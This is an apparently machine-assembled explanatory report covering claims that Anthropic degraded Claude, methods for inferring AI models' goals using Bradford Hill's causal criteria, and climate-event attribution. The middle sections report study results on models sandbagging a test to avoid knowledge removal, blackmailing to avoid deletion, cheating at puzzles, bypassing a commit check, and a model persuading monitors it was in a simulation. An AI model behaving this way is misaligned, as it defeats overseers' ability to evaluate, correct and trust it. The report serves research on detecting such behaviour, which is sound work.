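Anthropic also acknowledges another possible cause. On 9 November, two weeks before complaints rose sharply, the company released Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). РБК-Україна reports that Arbus confirmed Anthropic had deliberately limited some of Fable 5.2's research abilities that could greatly speed up AI development. He distinguished this from sabotage because the model is less capable and isn't trying to spoil anyone's work. The distinction is reasonable, but a user who sees only a poor result can't tell which one caused it. If Arbus is right that Opus 5.5 lacks the latest training changes, the limits also can't explain the problems with that model.

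### The hidden limits of June

Anthropic had secretly limited Claude before. For the first two days after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the company made the model less effective on requests related to building frontier language models, without telling users or passing the requests to another model. The possible methods included altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

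The policy did appear in the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a model. Critics found it there, and Fortune (2026) reported that they included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. In a statement to WIRED, quoted in Willison's *11th June 2026* (2026), the company said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier version described the original safeguards.

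This episode makes the November accusations easier to believe, because it shows that the company was once willing to weaken answers without notice. However, the June limits covered requests about frontier language models, so they probably would not have applied to a pixel-art generator or a dating service. The episode also shows that spontaneous reporting can do little to reveal a hidden cause. A user who got a weak answer in June had no reason to suspect anything, and the outcry was about a policy in a document, not a pattern in users' reports.

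### What a confession is worth

Schirano also claimed that when he confronted Claude, it would say "it was a mistake" without giving an explanation. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, objected on his blog that questioning a model this way proves nothing. According to РБК-Україна, he said that a model will almost always apologise after a session goes badly, even if its decision was right.

In Bayesian terms, the apology has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If Claude apologises in 95% of sessions where it did something wrong and 90% of sessions where it did not, an apology multiplies the odds of wrongdoing by only 1.06. Both percentages are invented, but anyone could measure them by accusing the model after sessions that went well. An apology would be stronger evidence if it named a specific change that the user had missed, because the user could then look for it in the code.

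### Earlier waves of complaints

Users have several times before accused Anthropic of making Claude worse, with mixed results. In August 2024 the company said it hadn't changed the model and had found no widespread problem. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* suggested that users' expectations had risen and that the quality of answers naturally varies.

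A year later, the complaints had a real cause. Some users suspected that Anthropic was throttling performance, but the company found two bugs affecting Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality on purpose. After another wave of complaints in April 2026, the company again traced the problem to its own errors, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*.

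In both of these later waves, users were right that something had gone wrong, but Anthropic attributed it to technical faults rather than intent. Three waves are far too few to establish a base rate, and Anthropic was investigating itself each time. Still, they suggest that a wave of complaints is fairly good evidence of a fault but weak evidence that it was intentional.

The April complaints also included a more systematic analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD. VentureBeat reports that she supported it with 6,852 session files from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Session files can include work that went well, which a collection of complaints leaves out.

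### Searching with a denominator

Drug regulators now supplement reports with *active surveillance*, searching health records or insurance claims for a reaction instead of waiting for someone to report it. The records also show how many people took the drug and stayed well, so regulators can calculate how often the reaction occurs among people who take the drug.

Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts was a form of active surveillance. It covered the company's red-team work, training environments, many kinds of evaluation and the logs of helper agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again.

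Anthropic searched so widely because its July review had missed the fourth incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts for that review, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and is investigating the incidents independently.

Choosing the denominator is difficult even with complete data. The first three incidents involved six runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed in July, or about 4 in 100,000. All four incidents involved seven runs among 481 million, or about 1.5 in 100 million. The second rate is roughly 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from settings where such an incident was much less likely. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had a hard target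 and accidental internet access, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

The search may also have missed incidents. It found all four known cases, but at the 95% confidence level that result is compatible with a method that finds only 47% of such cases. Claude's second-stage reviews could share the weakness of the monitors that accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. A search that starts from signs of internet access would also miss a model that damaged code on an isolated machine.

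For the same reason, the search can't settle the November claims. Anthropic doesn't list customers' sessions among the transcripts, and it was looking for a different kind of harm. To test the claims, investigators could randomly sample coding sessions from users who agreed to share them, including both AI research and ordinary programming. Reviewers who didn't know which model did the work or whether the user had complained could then count unexplained harmful changes in each group. Publicity could no longer inflate the count, but a higher rate in Claude's AI research sessions would still need an explanation, since either sabotage or the deliberate limits on Fable 5.2 could cause it.

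## Do Bradford Hill's criteria help to infer a model's goals?

A pattern in many reports or test runs is only an association, and someone still has to decide what causes it. Epidemiologists' best-known guide to that decision comes from Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who helped to link smoking with lung cancer. *The environment and disease* (Hill, 1965) lists nine "viewpoints" to consider before calling an association causal. Hill's underlying question was whether there is "any other answer equally, or more, likely than cause and effect".

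| Viewpoint | What to look for | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | A large difference in risk | Smokers died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers |
| Consistency | Similar results from different kinds of study | Studies that followed smokers and studies that began with cancer patients both found the link |
| Specificity | An effect limited to certain people and diseases | Nickel refiners had more cancers of particular kinds, but not more deaths from other causes |
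| Temporality | The cause comes first | A diet may lead to a slow disease, or the early disease may change what patients eat |
| Gradient | More exposure, more disease | Lung cancer deaths rose with the number of cigarettes smoked a day |
| Plausibility | A believable mechanism | A 19th-century essayist thought it absurd to blame typhus on lice, which do spread it |
| Coherence | No serious conflict with known facts | Lung cancer became more common after smoking did |
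| Experiment | Removing the cause reduces the effect | Fewer workers fall ill after a factory reduces the dust in its workshop |
| Analogy | A similar cause has a similar effect | After thalidomide, doctors could accept weaker evidence against another drug in pregnancy |

Hill avoided defining causation. For preventing disease, he thought, what matters is whether changing the suspected cause changes how often the disease occurs.

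### Hill's warning and his critics

Hill did not want his viewpoints to become "hard and fast rules of evidence", and wrote that none of them was indispensable. Later writers usually make an exception for temporality, since a cause must come before its effect. People have used the list as a set of rules anyway. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes teachers for presenting it as a checklist without a method for deciding when to tick a box or how to reach a verdict from the ticks. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* argues that assessors should first ask what would have happened without the suspected cause, and that some of the viewpoints may then help little.

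Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, compared Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints with three newer methods. One uses diagrams with arrows to show which other factors could affect both the suspected cause and the disease. Another, the "causal pie", shows which combinations of factors are enough to produce the disease. The third, GRADE, rates how certain a body of evidence is. Shimonovich and colleagues found support for strength, temporality, plausibility and experiment, but little use for coherence and analogy.

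It also suggested changes to the other three. Because few causes have only one effect, Shimonovich and colleagues would replace specificity with negative controls, which are outcomes that the suspected cause could not plausibly affect. If those outcomes change too, some other factor is probably influencing the results. When results differ between populations, the researchers would ask why instead of just counting the difference as inconsistency. They also trust gradients less than many epidemiologists do. For example, if heavier drinkers live in more crowded homes, and crowding spreads tuberculosis, tuberculosis will rise with drinking even if alcohol does not contribute to it.

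Drug-safety researchers have tested some of Bradford Hill's viewpoints on drugs whose side effects are already known. *Incorporating Spontaneous Reporting System Data to Aid Causal Inference* (2015) describes a classifier that used measures based on these viewpoints to separate real side effects from coincidences. It scored between 0.883 and 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding measures of specificity, gradient and experiment significantly improved on using strength and timing alone. *Supervised Adverse Drug Reaction Signalling Framework Imitating Bradford Hill's Causality Considerations* (2016) also found that the experiment measure seemed good at telling real side effects from coincidences. These tests relied on cases with known answers, which nobody has for the goals of AI models.

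### Why a goal is harder to study than smoking

Researchers can see who smokes, but not which models have a particular goal. The claim "this model acts as it does because it pursues goal G" therefore has two parts, that the model has G and that G led to the action. Investigators can only change things that would matter to a model with G, such as what it gains by acting, and check whether its behaviour changes as they would expect if it had G.

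*If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many different contexts. Under this definition, claims about a model's motivations can be tested without assuming that it has humanlike desires. The essay also warns that a model may be "split-brained", with one part driving an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. In that case, there may be no single answer to what the model wanted.

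### Strength

Strength would count in favour of G if the model misbehaved far more often when misbehaving served G. In epidemiology, a large difference is hard to explain away. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) justifies this viewpoint with the E-value, which is calculated from the risk ratio (RR):

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value is the risk ratio a hidden factor would need with both smoking and cancer to explain the whole association between them. It is about 3.4 for an observed risk ratio of 2, and about 19.5 for an observed risk ratio of 10. A hidden factor that strong should be easy to notice.

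Such hidden factors are a smaller problem in experiments on models, because researchers can change the input themselves and keep everything else the same. It is harder to work out how the model interpreted the change. Gerson and Aditya studied a version of the maths test on which DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly. The prompt included a warning that R1 would not be deployed, and would have knowledge removed, if it scored above 50%. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could score nearly 100%. These results are weaker evidence of self-preservation than they look, because R1 was also told that the testers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, which helped it to misread the warning as an instruction to fail.

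When Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and moved the consequences to a changelog, which stated that they still applied, the rate fell to 4.2%. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero. Their conclusion that confusion fully explains the behaviour goes slightly too far, because the edit also made the consequences less prominent, which might have weakened the reaction of a model that cared about them. Still, the original 60% rate clearly does little to show which explanation is right.

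A high rate of harm can also come from a goal that the prompt supplied. In one setting of *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), 45.3% of runs ended in a harmful action. The model either took that action or refused in 76.8% of runs, and 59.0% of those runs were harmful. A less capable model could therefore have a lower rate of harm because it reached that choice less often, whatever its goals.

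### Consistency

A model with goal G should pursue it in different settings and by different means. However, the same behavior across settings could also come from a general habit of finishing tasks whatever the consequences, or from a misleading phrase that researchers copied into every prompt. Hill gave more weight to similar results "reached in quite different ways" than to repeats of the same study, and ten versions of one shutdown scenario are much closer to repeats.

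Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of harmful behaviour on models from six developers. If all the models misbehave in the same scenario, the likely explanation is the scenario or something their training has in common, rather than a goal peculiar to one model. But in the experiment with the funding pitch for a surveillance company, Kimi K2.5 often warned the investors and DeepSeek V3.2 never did, so the scenario alone can't explain the warnings.

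Inconsistent behavior can rule out a goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated egregiously at puzzles and that instructions rarely stopped it. Most of the cheating disappeared when the model had to play against a human. If its goal were to win at any cost, it should have kept cheating. It may instead have believed that any method is allowed in a solo puzzle, which would not necessarily lead it to cheat against a human.

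Consistency across settings helps to distinguish between explanations only when the same innocent explanation doesn't apply to every setting. A result also may not hold beyond the cases tested. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, changing the condition lowered the harmful share of decided runs by about 16 percentage points for the conflicts tested, but the range of plausible changes included zero when the analysis allowed for other goals and harms.

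### Gradient

If a model pursues the goal G, it should misbehave more as the benefit to G grows. An innocent explanation often predicts the same gradient, because the model may read a larger benefit as a stronger hint about what the tester wants, or the task may be harder when the benefit is larger.

The result of a dose-response test also depends on the choice of dose. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 285 prompts in which a model could put a protected subject first or weigh up the physical consequences. Inserting reasoning that prioritised protection made the model more likely to put the subject first. Giving models more time to think did not generally have this effect, and several became less likely to put the subject first. Models can use extra thinking time to compare the consequences better as well as to reason about protection, so thinking time was a poor measure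 of the dose. The missing gradient therefore does not contradict the insertion experiment.

A better test changes something that should affect the behaviour if the model has the suspected goal, but not if the innocent explanation is true. For example, some models make their work look successful when it isn't, and a single transcript may not show whether they do this deliberately or because they lack ability. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests checking whether the behaviour varies with the level of oversight. If it becomes more common when nobody is checking, lack of ability is a poor explanation, because less oversight doesn't make the task harder.

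Comparing rates across conditions can also provide evidence against a motive. Aditya and Gerson changed the recipient of the funding pitch and kept the content the same. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If the model's main goal had been to expose wrongdoing, it should have told the reporter and the regulator more often. The results fit better with a concern for people whose money was at risk, though that was probably not the model's only motive.

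### Experiment

Hill thought that experiments could give the strongest support for a causal claim, and they are much easier with models than with people. Researchers can rewrite the environment or use resampling to see which parts of a transcript matter. But an experiment helps identify a goal only if the innocent explanation predicts a different result.

Experiments on blackmail show why one test may not be enough to infer a model's goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a study in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed a person who threatened to delete it. The model did this in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% of runs without that instruction. The instruction may have pushed the model towards drastic action, or the model may have valued its survival but thought about it less without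 the reminder. The second explanation is less likely because a separate study found that sentences of self-preservation reasoning had a negligible effect on how often models blackmailed someone. Neither study explains why the model still chose blackmail in 18% of runs without the instruction.

### The weaker viewpoints

Specificity is useful as a negative control. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with ordinary business content, Kimi K2.5's disclosures fell from 65% to zero, so the model wasn't adding warnings to every pitch. This shows that the surveillance material triggered the disclosures, but several motives could still explain them.

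Temporality is usually easy to satisfy, because any goal that training produced existed before the action. It can help in assessing the model's stated reasons, since a justification that first appears after the action may be a rationalisation. A justification that appears before the action could have contributed to it, but did not necessarily do so.

Plausibility and analogy are weak criteria here because they lead investigators to assume human motives. A model learns from human writing, so it can produce the language of self-preservation without having that goal. Investigators may still see self-preservation as the natural reason for a model to resist shutdown, because people fear death. The true explanation may also be one that no human analogy would suggest, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5's made-up search results. Coherence rules out explanations that conflict with what developers know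 about a model's training, but many others usually remain.

Plausibility has a firmer basis in medicine than it did in 1965. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* (Fedak, Bernal and colleagues, 2015) describes how genetics and molecular biology have improved researchers' ability to explore causal links. The equivalent for AI would be a reliable way to read a model's internal activity, but the available tools aren't good enough yet.

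### A protocol for model forensics

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, tries to identify the motives of real models. Its researchers built six environments in which models do something concerning while acting as agents. They read the chain of thought only to find hypotheses about the motive, then test each one by changing the environment. Since nobody knows the true motive, they rely on agreement between independent experiments, much as Hill relied on agreement between different kinds of study.

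The paper concludes that frontier models, unlike weaker ones, exploit flaws in their scoring strategically. But its most detailed account of a motive is about Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Kimi's task was to improve the checking of data types in a software library. It had to install a check that runs whenever someone tries to commit (save) a change to the project, add a small marker file, and commit that file. But the library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by using a workaround. It used a workaround in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes included claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

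The investigators asked whether Kimi was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding effort, workarounds should become rarer as the number of errors fell, and their rate did fall smoothly. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes have said to leave the errors alone when the investigators described the task in the third person, but it never did. They concluded that Kimi tends to choose the option that takes less work.

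The gradient alone doesn't prove this. A conscientious programmer might fix three old errors but decide that 300 were outside the scope of the request. The third-person answers count against that explanation, but the same model's judgement can depend heavily on how researchers ask. According to a reader's comment on *why did my model do that*, Kimi K2 Thinking read the file containing the answer to a guessing game. When asked about this later, it called it legitimate 80% of the time if the question continued its own run, and 0% of the time if the question was in the third person. So Kimi may also have judged the type errors differently during the run. Researchers could test this by keeping all 300 errors but providing a tool that fixes them in a single step. A model that avoids effort should then stop using workarounds, while one that thinks the errors are out of scope should still leave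 them alone.

The investigators then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, and only a broad review would catch the workaround. If Kimi was trying to hide its workarounds, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after a workaround than after fixing every error. It didn't, and the investigators found no substantial evidence of misalignment.

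They accept that this result could be wrong if Kimi recognised or misunderstood the test, or if they designed it badly. Kimi may also have known that it was breaking the rules but been unwilling to cover it up, as some people will break a rule but not lie about it. In that case, the action would be misalignment even in the narrow sense, and the test would have missed it.

The verdict also depends on that narrow sense of misalignment. In the broad sense, a tendency to avoid work that the user asked for is already misalignment, and the evidence for that tendency is fairly good.

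Investigators could test their methods on cases where they know the answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an attempt in which two versions of a model send money to the same wrong email address, which differs from a friend's by one letter. One version has instructions to do this secretly. The other is doing its job normally, but the researchers have altered the address in its context. A good forensic method should incriminate only the first. A set of such pairs would start to give investigators labelled cases like those drug-safety researchers already have, although a model with secret instructions may behave differently from one whose training gave it a bad goal.

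### A demand for stronger evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies describing models' failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, claim more about motives than their evidence supports. They distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does and how often. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has harmful effects in realistic use. Claims about intent need causal-mechanistic evidence, which shows why the behaviour happens and requires researchers to intervene and rule out other explanations. By this standard, the Kimi experiments offer some causal evidence that effort affects Kimi's behaviour, but not that Kimi intends to deceive anyone.

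In their own tests, Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model answers with different AI judges and cut-off rules, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, after which 5.9% of its coherent answers to other questions counted as misaligned, compared with the 4.0% an earlier study had reported after training on harmful code. Two tools for detecting deception from a model's internal activity wrongly flagged between 87% and 100% of responses in several harmless settings, including sarcasm and a game of giving wrong answers.

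Their checklist for researchers covers four stages of a study:

- **Defining the behaviour:** state how to measure it, what doesn't count, and two to five innocent explanations for the same pattern.
- **Building the test:** vary the wording and setting, and include harmless cases that look similar on the surface.
- **Running it:** repeat each prompt, check AI judges against human ones, and report how much the results vary.
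- **Drawing conclusions:** say which innocent explanations remain plausible. For a causal claim, intervene and show that the target behaviour changes more than related behaviours do.

This checklist is more practical than Hill's list for designing an experiment, because it requires researchers to write down the rival explanations at the start. But it could be misused in the same way. A researcher can list five weak alternatives, rule them all out and miss the right explanation. Gupta and colleagues say that completing the checklist doesn't guarantee sufficient evidence.

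No outside reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but Gupta and colleagues answer three objections in it. One is some researchers' view that words like "deception" are useful shorthand. Gupta and colleagues accept such words if each study defines them. Another objection is that strict standards could stifle early exploratory work. Gupta and colleagues consider this work valuable as long as researchers label it as exploratory.

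The most serious objection is that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous. Tobacco companies and other industries delayed regulation long after the harm was apparent by calling for more evidence. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting, as long as nobody describes an uncertain finding as settled. Hill similarly thought, in his lecture, that slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, since little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up smoking.

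## How is the influence of climate change on one weather event calculated?

Bradford Hill's viewpoints help to decide whether something is a cause at all. Climate scientists who study a single heatwave or flood usually start from the knowledge that people have warmed the planet, and compare two probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance per year of an event at least as extreme as the one that happened, in today's climate. The second, p₀, is the chance of the same thing in a climate without human influence, which is the counterfactual baseline. The *risk ratio* (RR) and the *fraction of attributable risk* (FAR) are two ways of expressing the difference:

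RR = p₁ / p₀

FAR = 1 − p₀ / p₁ = 1 − 1 / RR

If the event has a yearly probability of 0.04 now and would have had 0.01 without warming, the risk ratio is 4 and the FAR is 0.75.

### What a FAR of 0.75 means

An event at least this extreme would occur in about 40 of every 1,000 years in today's climate, compared with about 10 without warming. The extra 30 years are 75% of the 40, and the FAR measures only this share. It describes a class of events, so it doesn't mean that warming supplied 75% of the heat or caused 75% of the deaths in any one event.

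The prior probability of 0.80 in the amoxicillin case was also a FAR, but Lane's group then adjusted it using evidence about the individual child. A study of weather odds estimates only the rate for a class of events, without adjusting it for the details of the particular event. The storyline approach examines those details by tracing the event's causal chain.

People misread the FAR. *Q&A* (Tandon, 2024), an article on the website Carbon Brief, describes a study of Hurricane Harvey that estimated a FAR of about three-quarters for the storm's rainfall and about US$90 billion in damage, then multiplied the two to attribute US$67 billion to climate change. Critics objected that this treats a storm just below the chosen threshold as harmless, when it would have flooded many of the same houses. Some of the researchers who did the study later advised against using the FAR in this way. The general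 reason, according to *The attribution of human health outcomes to climate change* (Ebi, Haines and colleagues, 2025), is that harm rarely rises in proportion to the weather. This matters to anyone using a FAR to claim compensation for one flood.

### The European summer of 2003

In January 2003, the climate scientist Myles Allen was writing a commentary for *Nature* while the flooded Thames was about 30 centimetres from his kitchen door. A representative of the UK Met Office had said on the radio that it was impossible to attribute this flood to past emissions. Allen asked whether that would always be impossible or only was at the time. A few months later, central and western Europe had their hottest summer on record, with an estimated 20,000 excess deaths.

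*Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004) was the first formal study based on this idea. It defined the event as a summer in which the average temperature over much of continental Europe and the Mediterranean was more than 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average. Only the summer of 2003 had exceeded that threshold since the record began in 1851.

The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, described the method. Stott and colleagues first checked that the region's summers had warmed in a way that natural influences could not explain. They then used a climate model, HadCM3, to estimate the chance of passing 1.6°C with and without human influence. Both probabilities were uncertain, so they obtained a spread of possible FARs. The mean was 0.75, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in risk. *Attribution of singular weather events to climate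 change*, in the Encyclopédie de l'environnement, gives a range of 2 to 10 for the risk ratio and 0.5 to 0.9 for the FAR.

The study's more cautious main finding was that human influence had "very likely" (with more than 90% confidence) at least doubled the risk.

The IPCC listed several limits. An average over a whole season and most of a continent is a poor guide to a week of extreme heat in one city, and studying such a week would need a more detailed model. Stott and colleagues assumed that warming had raised summer temperatures without making them more variable, but there was some evidence of a weak increase in variability, which could also make extremes more common. Slow natural changes in the Atlantic might have contributed to the warm summers too.

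### The calculation, step by step

Later studies use more models and more statistics. The most detailed instructions come from World Weather Attribution, a group that often publishes its findings within weeks of an event. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020) describe the group's method in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*. They call the risk ratio a "probability ratio" because they use "risk" only for the danger to people, which also depends on how many people live in the area and how well prepared they are.

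The team first has to reduce the event to one number by choosing a variable, a region and a duration, ideally ones that match the harm. If heat in India mainly hurts people who work outdoors, afternoon temperature is a sensible choice. In Europe, the victims are more often elderly people indoors, and longer heatwaves do more damage, so a three-day average temperature may be better.

Next, the team looks for a trend in weather records. Philip and colleagues would like 150 years of consistent observations but rarely get them. Stations move, instruments change, and data are sometimes entered wrongly. In one case, a misplaced decimal point made a station's record show 660 millimetres of rain in a day.

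Even a long record contains few extreme events, so the team fits a curve to the record and uses it to estimate the probability of the rare ones. For the hottest day of each year, the usual choice is the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(hottest day ≤ x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ) / σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Here μ sets where the curve sits on the temperature scale, σ sets how widely it spreads, and ξ sets the shape of its tail. When ξ is negative, as it usually is for heat, the curve has an upper limit that no temperature can exceed. To bring in climate change, the team lets the curve move with the global average temperature T, smoothed over four years:

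μ = μ₀ + αT

The fit estimates α, which is how many degrees local extremes rise for each degree of global warming. It assumes σ and ξ stay the same, so the curve shifts without changing shape. For rainfall, the curve stretches in proportion instead, because warmer air can hold more moisture.

Suppose that in one city μ was 34.0°C before industrialisation, α is 1, and the world has since warmed by 1.3°C, so μ is now 35.3°C. If σ is 2 and ξ is −0.2, the chance that the hottest day of the year exceeds 40°C is 0.041 today and was 0.010 before industrialisation, which gives a risk ratio of 4.0. To estimate the uncertainty in this ratio, the team would refit the curve about 1,000 times, each time to a random sample of the years on record.

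The curve shows that the odds changed as the world warmed, but not why. The team needs climate models to find the cause, and first has to check that the models can produce this kind of event. A model's σ and ξ should agree with the observed values, within their margins of error. If fewer than two models pass, Philip and colleagues don't consider the result robust, because a single model usually understates the uncertainty.

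A model can pass and still be too wet or too warm overall. The team can correct for this by matching the event's rarity instead of its size. In a study of floods in Bangladesh in 2017, the observed rainfall averaged 14.2 millimetres a day over ten days, which happens about once in 11 years. In one model, rainfall that rare averaged 16.9 millimetres a day, so the researchers used that figure as the model's threshold.

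A second set of simulations that leaves out human emissions can then represent the world without warming. One study of the heavy rain that flooded northern England and Scotland in December 2015 did this with a very large number of runs. Rain that the model produced about once in 5 years in today's climate occurred about once in 10 years (range 6 to 18) without human influence. Alternatively, researchers can run the models from the 19th century to the present and fit the same moving curve to their output as to the observations.

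Finally, the team combines the observed and simulated results into a weighted average. It widens the margin of error if the models differ by more than chance would explain. If the observed and simulated trends are incompatible, it makes no attribution statement, because the models must omit something important or contain an important error.

### Degrees beside odds

Studies usually report a change in intensity as well as a change in odds. In the invented city, an event as rare as today's 40°C day would have reached only 38.7°C before industrialisation, so warming made it 1.3°C hotter. This increase and "four times as likely" are two measures of the same shift of the same curve, although 1.3°C can seem a small effect by comparison.

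Treating the FAR as warming's share of the heat is misleading. Without warming, the city's hottest day in a typical year would reach about 34.7°C. The 40°C day was 5.3°C hotter, and warming supplied 1.3°C of that difference, which is about a quarter, while the FAR is three-quarters.

For the rain that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016, researchers estimated from observations that the odds had risen by a factor of 2.8 (range 1.7 to 3.8) and the amount of rain by 17% (10% to 21%). The FAR is less useful when warming makes an event rarer. A 2013 cold spell in Peru had a risk ratio of 0.08, which means that such cold was about 12 times as common in the past. The formula gives a FAR of −11.5, which can't be interpreted as a fraction.

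### How the definition changes the answer

The risk ratio also depends on how extreme the event is. The table uses the same invented city and 1.3°C of warming throughout.

| Hottest day exceeds | Yearly probability now | Yearly probability without warming | Risk ratio | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38°C | 0.19 | 0.075 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 40°C | 0.041 | 0.010 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 42°C | 0.0039 | 0.00032 | 12 | 0.92 |
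| 43°C | 0.00064 | 0.00001 | 64 | 0.98 |
| 44°C | 0.00004 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |

The ratio rises steeply near 44°C because that is the upper limit of the old curve. There, a small error in the thermometer reading or in the estimate of ξ could turn a ratio of 64 into one of several hundred. In 2018, the record for the highest daily average temperature at the Dutch weather station in De Bilt was broken by 1.6°C. The new record was far above the fitted limit for 1900, which made the risk ratio infinite. Because that result depended on several assumptions, Philip and colleagues preferred to say that the event had been extremely unlikely around 1900.

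When a ratio is this unstable, its lower bound is usually more reliable. But Philip and colleagues advise against publishing only the lower bound, as the 2003 study's headline did, because the lower bound understates the most likely result and most popular accounts drop the words "at least". The change in intensity seems a better figure to put first, since it is 1.3°C in every row of the table.

The choice of region also matters, because temperatures averaged over a large area vary less from year to year than those at a single station, so the same warming is larger relative to that variation. If the invented city's σ were 1 instead of 2, and the event were just as rare today, the risk ratio would be about 29 instead of 4. Two teams could therefore study the same heatwave, make no mistakes, and publish ratios that differ by a factor of seven. Philip and colleagues ask teams to write down how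 they defined the event and why, which lets readers see where the difference came from but doesn't remove it.

### Why heat is easier than storms or drought

Scientists trust these calculations most for heat, because a warmer atmosphere makes hot days hotter fairly directly and models reproduce this effect well. One study cited by Tandon found that warming made a 2019 French heatwave 1.5°C to 3°C hotter and about 100 times as likely.

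Storms and droughts depend much more on how the air moves, which is harder to simulate and partly a matter of chance. To represent a hurricane, a climate model must divide the world into squares about 25 kilometres wide, and for short cloudbursts about one kilometre wide. Squares 200 kilometres wide are too large. Droughts are also difficult because they can involve rainfall, soil, rivers and heat, and scientists can define them by any of these.

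The results are often inconclusive. For the 2015 Ethiopian drought, the estimated risk ratio ranged from 0.3 to 5, so climate change could have made the drought less likely or much more likely. This range rules out only very large effects. For damaging winds in Europe, observed and simulated trends have been incompatible, and changes in land roughness seem to matter much more than climate change.

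Climate models can also be unreliable for extreme heat. Many show a strong rise in temperature on India's hottest afternoons, but observations show none, because air pollution and irrigation have held temperatures down. The models leave out irrigation and probably underestimate the effect of pollution, so researchers did not use them. In a study of the 2017 Mediterranean heatwave, the models exaggerated how much temperatures vary across the region, so the researchers made no formal attribution. Observations nevertheless suggested that such heat had become at least five times as likely since 1950.

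### Does the fitted curve measure warming?

In *On the attribution of weather events to climate change using empirically-fit extreme value distributions*, Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023) argue that the moving curve can attribute natural changes to human influence. They split 1,800 years of simulated climate with constant greenhouse gases into 18 pieces, each about as long as the real record, and fitted the curve to each piece. The simulation included no human influence, so a method that detects only human influence should have found values of α scattered around zero.

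For heat in south-eastern Australia, the median α was 4.9. Sherman and colleagues suspect El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that returns every few years, as the cause of this high value. If El Niño raises Australian extremes by 1°C and the global average by 0.2°C, the fit will show extremes rising 5°C for every degree of global warming, although El Niño caused both increases. Smoothing the global temperature over four years may not remove this effect completely.

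The 4.9 probably overstates the problem for real records. In the simulation, nearly all changes in global temperature are natural, whereas the real rise of about 1.1°C since the 19th century is mostly human-caused. When Sherman and colleagues ran the same test on simulations that included human influence, the median α for Australia was only 0.4. Real observations gave a higher value, about 2, but the researchers suspect that natural variability has inflated it.

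They also reexamined two other studies by World Weather Attribution:

- In Siberia, where a station recorded 38°C in 2020, the estimate of α was 1.8, with a range from −1.2 to 4.8. It depended heavily on whether the fit included the 2020 reading.
- In Madagascar, the study of the 2019–2021 drought had fitted its curve to only 14 data points. Sherman and colleagues think this is far too few, though they agree with the original study that the data show no clear effect of warming.

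World Weather Attribution doesn't seem to have published a reply, but its 2020 protocol had already dealt with some of these points. The protocol warns that a trend can have causes other than global warming, and recommends checking for El Niño. In the Ethiopian study, for example, researchers estimated how rare the drought would have been without El Niño. The group has also usually excluded the event that prompted a study from the fit, because including an extreme year exaggerates the trend.

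Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that the group requires evidence from several climate models as well as the curve, which is the best defence of its method. They tested only the part of the method that uses observations, and mostly with a single model. Their criticism is therefore most serious for studies that rely mainly on observations. They sensibly suggest trying the fit on simulations without human influence, which would show how large a trend can appear naturally.

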